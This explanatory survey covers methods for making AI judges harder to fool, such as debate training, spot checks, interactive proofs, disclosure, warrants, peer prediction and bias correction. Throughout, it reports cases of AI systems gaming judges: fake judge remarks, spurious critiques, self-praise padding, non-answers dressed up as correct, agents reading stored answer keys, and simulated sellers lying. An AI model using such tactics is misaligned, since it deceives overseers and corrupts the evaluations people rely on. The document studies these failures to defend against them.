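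Having the judge write its own solution first turns a credibility judgment into verification, so it needs a judge that can do the task. Zhou's judge could solve 93% of the problems. On harder programming tasks, Zhou had judges choose the best of 16 programs and measured how far their approval exceeded the share that passed hidden tests. Writing a solution first reduced this excess from 38 to 23 points for an 8B judge, but raised it from 59 to 64 for a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. A judge overseeing a much stronger model would often fail at the task too.

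### Training with a critic

Debate is meant to help a judge that cannot solve the problem itself. *AI safety via debate* proposed it as a training method, although most experiments have used it only to judge finished answers. In August 2026, Google DeepMind published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, in which a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learned to act as both a solver, which answered competition-style mathematics problems, and a critic, which argued against those answers. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each exchange eight times. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favor, and the critic's was the remaining share.

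The judge could solve about 67% of the problems. The solver started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was judging a stronger one. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the researchers used the true answers as the reward. The critic therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the accuracy lost by relying on the judge.

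A two-point gain is small, and the comparison pools only three runs without a critic and four with one, plus a single run with true answers. After the peak, accuracy fell without a critic while the reward kept rising, but with a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak through many more steps. This difference matters more than the gain because a developer who has no answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks and so cannot stop training there.

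The transcripts without a critic show how the judge became less reliable. The solver began adding remarks written as if they came from the judge or an opponent. These appeared in about 90% of answers when training was 30% complete and in nearly all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Other attempts to protect the judge failed. Having it compare two answers led to faster hacking than having it score one. Training the model on only a fifth of the problems also sped up hacking. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to each problem. If so, a model can learn to fool a judge from relatively few examples.

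#### The critic's own hacking

In early runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solver was right. Accuracy then collapsed, according to the team's post. The researchers fixed this by penalizing critiques over a set limit, which they varied from 50 to 150 words.

Some real errors take more than 150 words to explain, so under the limit a critic may lose to a wrong answer. The limit also did not make the critic honest. One version of the instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely later, because it was rewarded more for winning. It also used bold type and capital letters to insist on flaws, some of them trivial. A critic rewarded instead for persuading the judge of the true verdict improved only slowly, although a separate test showed that the same model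 could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

The researchers accept some dishonesty from the critic because they plan to deploy only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. Accepting this dishonesty is reasonable as long as the critic's objections push the solver toward correct answers, but it leaves no reason to trust the critic's statements outside training.

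The paper compares its results with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on easier mathematics problems. The solver's accuracy rose there too, but the hacking got worse during training because the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Accuracy can rise even while hacking gets worse. If a judge accepts only 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, it misjudges most right answers, but a right answer is still four times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one.

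The DeepMind team points out that the Qwen model could solve most of those problems before training, and that the judge was already accurate. They think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. The word limit may also explain part of the difference, since DeepMind's critic had no such limit and overwhelmed the judge. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models on prover-estimator debate, using long-context problems with checkable answers, and found misaligned incentives despite careful efforts to match the rewards to the theory.

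### Tasks with no answer key

In the mathematics experiments, the researchers could detect hacking because they checked the model's answers against the correct ones instead of relying on the judge. On a task with no answer key, they would have seen only a rising reward. Debate may also work unusually well in mathematics, because a critic can point to a line that doesn't follow. The DeepMind team warns that in subjective areas a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

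Researchers can study such tasks by giving the judge a known weakness. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3 4B to follow instructions or give health advice. A Qwen3.5 27B judge scored each answer against a list of criteria, and a second judge added a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. The model exploited the bonus in six of eight settings. The researchers think the rewarded feature was too rare in the other two for the model to discover it in time.

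Rewarding self-praise did the most damage to health advice. Before training, the model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, a test of such advice. Training without any bonus raised the score to 47.4, but training with a judge that rewarded self-praise lowered it to 36.1, because the model learned to praise its answers at the expense of their quality.

The model exploited a feature sooner when good answers already tended to contain it. In the instruction-following runs, it took about 116 steps to exploit a preference for certain words, which were slightly more common in successful answers, and 478 to exploit self-praise, which was less common in them. This is worrying because a sensible judge would rely on the features that accompany good answers. The experiment is artificial in that the researchers chose the size of the bonus, and they used an AI judge's score to measure real quality during training.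 But Wang and colleagues also cite reports of self-praise, flattery and padding from training runs in which nobody had planted a bias.

For tasks with no answer key, the DeepMind team suggests using a stronger judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth. Liu, Yu and colleagues had already tried a version of this on general user requests in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), with gpt-oss-120b as the stronger judge. They taught smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores, then trained three other models to score well with those judges.

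When the small judges scored answers without reasoning, the trained models eventually earned close to the top score from them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, delayed this but did not prevent it. When the small judges reasoned first, the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose too, which looked like success. An ordinary test before training would have shown little difference between the two kinds of judge. Agreement with gpt-oss-120b was about 88% for the 14B judge without reasoning and 89% for an 8B judge with it, on a scale where 100% is perfect agreement.

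Llama 3.1 8B, one of the trained models, had learned to win the judge's approval by avoiding the task and surrounding its non-answer with text that made it look correct, including a favorable assessment of itself. This also worked on other judges. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred Llama's output to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed Llama above much stronger models such as Gemini 2.5.

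The small judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and may have picked up its weaknesses along with its standards. When Liu and colleagues left out that step, the trained models fooled only the small judges. A stand-in with no connection to the training judge might therefore be safer, although GPT-4.1 had no such connection and was also fooled. The researchers discovered the models' strategy by reading the answers themselves. All of the more than 100 answers they inspected used it, and gpt-oss-120b still accepted it after they rewrote its instructions to warn against it.

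## Spot checks, disclosure and penalties for false claims

Besides warning the judge, developers can increase the chance that a model's false claim is detected, or the penalty for making one. The simplest method is to verify a few claims in every report.

### Random checks

Suppose an agent makes a great many claims and 10% of them are false. A judge that verifies 20 of them at random finds at least one false claim with probability

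1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

The result is about the same for a thousand claims as for a million. It is very different if only one of a report's 100 claims is false but the rest of the report depends on it. Checking 20 claims at random then has a 20% chance of finding the false one, and the judge would have to check 95 for a 95% chance. Random checks are therefore much better at catching an agent that is careless throughout than one that hides a single crucial failure.

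If all 20 checked claims are true, the judge can be 95% confident that less than about 14% of the claims are false, but it learns little about any particular claim it did not check. A judge that can tell which claims matter most should verify those every time and sample from the rest. It should choose carefully, because a few badly chosen questions made judges easier to fool in the debate experiment with invented continents.

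The judge should also sample from a list the agent did not write, such as the files in the folder, and check that sample against the log. Otherwise it would miss omissions like Grok-4.6's. If an agent skipped 10 of 100 files, a random sample of 20 would include at least one skipped file about 90% of the time. The agent must not know in advance which files the judge will pick.

Developers can also plant test cases to catch dishonest agents. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a contract-review test with 47 cases, one of which had a faulty answer key that required the agent to report a single period as a fatal violation. No honest agent would give that answer. Agents that had found the stored answers passed all 47 cases, while the same system passed 68.1% when it could not reach them. Wahi now plants impossible cases so that a perfect score triggers an audit. A developer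 could similarly ask an agent to review a nonexistent file and see whether it claims to have done so. Planted cases stop working once agents learn to recognize them.

### Checks with a known error rate

The arithmetic above assumes that whoever checks a claim never makes a mistake. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, drop that assumption. In computer science, an interactive proof is a procedure in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover until it has good reason to accept or reject a claim. Here the prover is a language model and the verifier is a person with limited time. The method needs two bounds for each check:

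- *q*, the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly
- *c*, the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly

A false claim then passes a check with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q).

This assumes the worst case, in which a false claim passes every check the person gets wrong. The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it only after it has passed enough checks to bring the product of these probabilities down to a preset limit, such as 5%. With that limit, if both bounds are correct, the person will accept a false claim at most 5% of the time, regardless of the model's output.

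In Zhang and colleagues' main example, a model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once, then picks one at random and checks it against the records. If one of 100 requirements fails, a correct check finds the conflict 1% of the time, so *q* is 0.99. If the organizer carries out 90% of checks correctly, each passed check has a bound of 0.991, and it takes 332 passed checks to bring the combined bound down to 5%. Checking every requirement twice would be better, because it takes 200 checks and misses the conflict only about 1% of the time, if the organizer's mistakes are independent.

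Extra checks also make the organizer more likely to fail a true claim by mistake. If every mistake led to a rejection, a correct schedule would have practically no chance of passing all 332 checks.

The method works better when each check is likely to expose an error. To test whether a matrix *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, a person can pick a random vector of zeros and ones, multiply it by *B* and then by *A*, and compare the result with *C* times the same vector. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time, and the test takes far less work than multiplying the matrices. In a worked example, Zhang and colleagues aim to accept false claims at most 5% of the time and reject true ones at most 10% of the time. Five such tests meet both targets, limiting these error rates to 3.3% and 8.9%. Multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort misses the first target, at 6.2%.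 But the researchers assumed rather than measured how error-prone each task is for people. Halving the assumed difficulty of direct multiplication lets it meet both targets too.

They also ran simulations in which one model questioned another about its answers to difficult exam questions. The questioner chose its own challenges, so the guarantee did not apply. The table shows how often the questioner accepted the other model's initial answer unchanged.

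| Answering model | Questioning model | Test | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPQA Diamond | 4% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 15% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 32% | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 37% | 73% |

Claude Haiku 4.5's approval was good evidence that an answer was right on GPQA Diamond, but it was no evidence of that on the harder test, where the model accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. A developer who had measured the model's reliability only on GPQA Diamond would have trusted it too much on the harder test.

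The guarantee also covers only one review of one claim, while a model in training makes many thousands of attempts. If a model submits 20 false claims and each independently has a 5% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one is accepted is 64%.

### Signals that cost more to fake

A judge that cannot check a claim can still learn from it if making the claim is less burdensome for honest authors than for dishonest ones. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence considered employers who cannot tell able applicants from less able ones. A degree can help them do so even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to get. Suppose a degree brings 10 in extra pay, and the effort of getting it is equivalent to losing 6 in pay for an able person and 14 for a less able one. Only able people will get the degree, so employers can treat it as evidence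 of ability.

Language models remove much of this difference in effort for written work. A detailed technical report used to take far more effort from someone who had not done the work or did not understand it. If a model makes such a report easy for everybody to write, everybody will write one, and readers can no longer use the report to tell who did the work. Asking for longer reports would not help, because it would add about as much effort for honest authors as for dishonest ones.

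STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires each submission to include a video of an author explaining the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, its program committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The video is an attempt to make this harder again. Authors who understand their proof can explain it easily, while others must study it first or read out a script that a model wrote. Because reading a script is easy, live questions would probably be a better test. Either would show only that the author understands the argument, which may still be wrong. The same rule would achieve little with AI agents, which can produce an explanation as easily as a report.

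### When silence is suspicious

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately studied sellers who can stay silent about quality but cannot lie about it, because buyers can check whatever sellers disclose. Suppose quality is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. If every seller stays silent, buyers expect an average quality of 5.5, so sellers with a quality of 6 or more gain by disclosing it. Buyers then expect an average of 3 from the sellers who stay silent, so those with a quality of 4 or 5 gain by disclosing too. This continues until every seller with a quality above 1 discloses, and buyers can infer that a silent seller has a quality of 1.

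Attaching a log is an AI agent's equivalent of disclosure, so an agent that could easily have attached one and did not should lose credibility. This reasoning depends on several assumptions that often fail for AI-written reports.

Buyers must be able to check the disclosure, so the log should come directly from the platform that runs the agent.

The judge must also know that the agent had something to disclose. Suppose half of all agents did good work. Of these, 80% still have a log and attach it, and the rest have lost theirs. Bad agents never attach one. An agent that attaches nothing still has a 17% chance of having done good work (0.1 out of 0.6). If the platform kept every log, every good agent would have one to attach, and the chance would fall to zero.

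Disclosure must be complete, too, or an agent can attach only the log of its one successful experiment.

Finally, the judge has to notice when authors leave something undisclosed, unlike the AI judges that gave high verifiability scores to medical answers with almost no citations. Authors have no reason to disclose anything to a judge that misses omissions, so a developer may have to require the log for acceptance.

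### Staking money on a claim

If someone may discover later that a claim was false, a penalty can discourage it in advance. A false claim does not pay when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the false claim.

If random audits catch 5% of false claims, the penalty has to be more than 20 times the gain.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen et al., 2026) tested such penalties in TruthMarketTwin, a simulated online marketplace in which GPT-4o played ten sellers and ten buyers for ten rounds. A high-quality product costs $4 to make and sells for $8. A low-quality one costs $2 and sells for $3, but a seller can advertise it as high-quality and charge $8. The lie earns the seller $6, compared with $4 for honestly selling a high-quality product. Buyers discover the true quality only after paying.

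Buyers could rate sellers in both versions of the market, but in one version sellers could also attach a warrant, a deposit of $8 that the seller loses if a buyer successfully challenges a false description. A challenge costs the buyer $1. If buyers challenge a share *p* of false warranted claims, a seller who lies earns 6 − 8*p* dollars on average. This is less than the $4 an honest seller earns when *p* is above one quarter. Buyers have a reason to challenge whenever they think a product has more than a one-in-eight chance of being fake.

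| Average per run, over five runs | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Products sold | 357 | 462 |
| Low-quality products sold as high-quality | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' total benefit | 776 | 1,485 |

Fake products fell from about 13% of sales to 3%, and both buyers and sellers earned more. With ratings alone, the researchers found signs that every seller planned to cheat near the end, when a bad rating would no longer matter. They also found that 63% of sellers planned to escape a bad reputation by starting again under a new identity.

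The comparison is unfair to ratings, because buyers had enough money to buy every product on offer and did so whatever the seller's rating. Prices were also fixed, so a bad rating didn't reduce a seller's income. Warrants should not have worked either, since a selfish seller could have lied without attaching one and still sold everything. The deposit alone therefore doesn't explain why cheating fell. GPT-4o may have expected buyers to avoid products without a warrant, or it may have taken the warrant rules as a sign that it should be honest. A model trained harder to maximize profit might discover that it could lie and leave off the warrant.

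Lei and colleagues also added messages about financial pressure to the sellers' chat channel. With warrants, sellers sold no fakes when the messages were about rising platform fees and an average of one per run when they were about debt. During a price war, however, warrants made little difference, and sellers sold 8.0 fakes compared with 9.8 under ratings alone. Under ratings alone, all three markets under financial pressure had fewer than 10 fakes, compared with 46 in the original market, where sellers could not talk to each other. Cheating may therefore depend on details of the set-up unrelated to penalties.

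Penalties work only if someone eventually discovers the truth. They therefore suit experience qualities, which buyers learn through use, much better than credence qualities, such as whether a car repair was necessary. If the car's owner never finds out, the chance of detection is close to zero and no practical penalty is large enough to deter a false claim. Wrongful penalties also discourage honest claims, so whoever rules on challenges must be reliable. Since an AI agent has no money of its own, the company that runs it has to pay the deposit. During training, a developer can lower the model's reward instead, though this encourages judge hacking if the grader misses some false claims.

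### Scoring answers by how well they predict others

When nobody will ever learn the right answer, a developer can compare several models' answers with one another. Peer prediction rewards an answer for helping to predict the other models' answers, on the assumption that models with real information about a question give answers that help predict one another.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use three roles. A model called the expert, which can be very weak, estimates how likely a second model is to give its answer. It then reads the answer of the model being scored and revises the estimate. The score is

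log(probability after reading / probability before).

If the expert raises the probability it assigns to the second model's answer from 50% to 80%, the score is 0.47 (using natural logarithms). If it lowers the probability from 50% to 20%, the score is −0.92. An evasive answer that leaves the probability at 50% scores zero. A weak model can serve as the expert because it doesn't need to judge which answer is true.

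Qiu and colleagues prove that answering honestly is each model's best strategy if the others are honest and all the models share the same background expectations. With many varied models, the result holds approximately even if their expectations differ.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The scores came from comparing four copies of Llama, one of which was told to deceive. The expert was a model with 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of Llama's size. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters.

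In separate tests, AI judges did worse than guessing at telling honest models from deceptive ones that were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked better as the size gap grew, even beyond 100 times. These results are encouraging for scalable oversight, although all the models date from 2024.

The method can score a wrong answer above a right one when models share an error. Suppose the second model gives a wrong answer that the expert had thought 60% likely. A first model that gives the same wrong answer might have raised the expert's estimate to 80%, which would score 0.29. One that gives the right answer might have lowered the estimate to 30%, which would score −0.69. The proof does not rule this out, because it concerns whether models report what they believe, and a model can sincerely believe a wrong answer. Models often make the same mistakes, as several did about the Lyme disease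 charity's website. The proof also doesn't cover collusion, in which models agree on a lie. The main experiment did not test either problem, because most of the copies in it had no instructions to deceive.

### Labels that fit together

Unsupervised elicitation uses agreement within a single model. The developer gives the model a set of unlabeled claims and searches for the true-or-false labels that are most consistent and easiest for the model to predict from one another. The developer hopes that these labels fit together because they are true. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) suggests why this can work as well as training on correct labels. A pretrained model has already learned many regularities from its training text, so the most coherent labels are the ones those regularities describe most simply. If so, the method should also reproduce what the model has learned wrongly.

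Truth may not be the most prominent pattern, either. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no information about this preference, and the paper's unsupervised method did no better than random guessing.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses more realistic misleading patterns to test a range of related methods on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. In one test, each mathematics problem had a right and a wrong solution, and a character in the prompt agreed with one of them at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points, while extra punctuation in one solution lowered it by less than 5. When the task was to judge the factual accuracy of political statements,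 nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy.

The methods were also about as confident on political opinions, which have no correct answer, as on mathematics. In another test, the methods had to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones after seeing almost only safe examples, because a developer looking for rare misconduct would have few malicious examples. The only method that did well had learned from a separate set of easy questions with known answers. It ranked a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one 87% of the time with the larger model and 67% with the smaller one, compared with 50% for guessing.

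Combining several methods only partly helped. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because developers would use these methods where they have no correct answers to check the labels against. Labels that sort claims by political leaning can be just as coherent as labels that sort them by truth.

### Evidence before the verdict

Developers can also reduce a judge's errors by changing how it reaches a verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) proposes a procedure called Proof-Before-Preference for comparing two summaries of a document. The judge first takes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support each note. It then scores the summaries using only these notes, which it can't change, and the scores decide the verdict.

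The researchers tested this on five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most tests, the two summaries were paraphrases by the same model, but labels attributed one to a language model and the other to an older kind of program. After the judge gave its verdict, the researchers switched the labels and let the judge reconsider. Judges that gave a verdict without Proof-Before-Preference changed it 76% to 85% of the time, compared with 5% to 22% for judges that used the method.

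Some of this stability could come from ties. When they saw no labels, judges using the procedure called 82% to 94% of equivalent pairs equal, while direct judges called almost none equal. But ties are unlikely to explain all of it, because judges that had to consider the same four criteria without fixed notes also called most pairs equal, yet changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts when the labels switched. Adding redundant text to a summary also raised its share of wins more with these judges (9 to 14 percentage points) than with direct judges (4 to 11) or Proof-Before-Preference (at most 2).

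A simpler version is to make the judge explain its score before giving it. Wahi tried this with a 2026 model that rated the quality of 54 collections of code, after four rounds of rewriting the scoring instructions had brought no gain. Exact matches with the reference scores rose from 42.6% to 51.9%, which is only five more matches, or three more than with the original instructions. A model had also supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores.

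These procedures help the judge use the evidence it has. Tapwal and colleagues' judges had the full document, so they could check a summary's accuracy. A judge that has only an agent's report can copy the report's claim of thorough testing into its notes, but that doesn't help it determine whether the tests ran.

### Correcting known biases

A developer who has some claims or comparisons with known answers can use them to correct the judge's confidence afterward. Suppose a judge assigns 80% confidence to its choice in many comparisons, but is right in only 65% of those where it chose the longer answer. The developer can lower the judge's confidence to 65% in those cases. *Multicalibration* makes these corrections for many overlapping groups at once, such as long answers, answers shown first and answers from the judge's own model family.

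*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this correction to Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model, on five sets of comparisons that mostly used human preferences as the standard. The correction learns from those preferences and from a numerical representation of each pair of answers, so it can find some biases that nobody has named. It reduced calibration errors linked to the answers' position by a median of about 64%, to their length by 60%, and to their model family by 46%. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points. Adding which answer was longer as an input reduced the remaining length-related error by about a third on average.

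The correction uses human preferences as its standard, so if people also favor confident or flattering answers, it will preserve that bias. Using truth as the standard would require verified claims.

The correction also goes out of date when authors change their behavior. In the earlier example of a copied cue, a correction learned before the copying would leave the judge 80% confident when only 50% of the sources with the cue were good. Regular spot checks can reveal the change. Suppose a developer verifies 20 random claims that carry the cue and raises an alarm if 12 or fewer are true. This check would catch a fall from 80% to 50% about 87% of the time, and would raise a false alarm about 3% of the time when nothing had changed.
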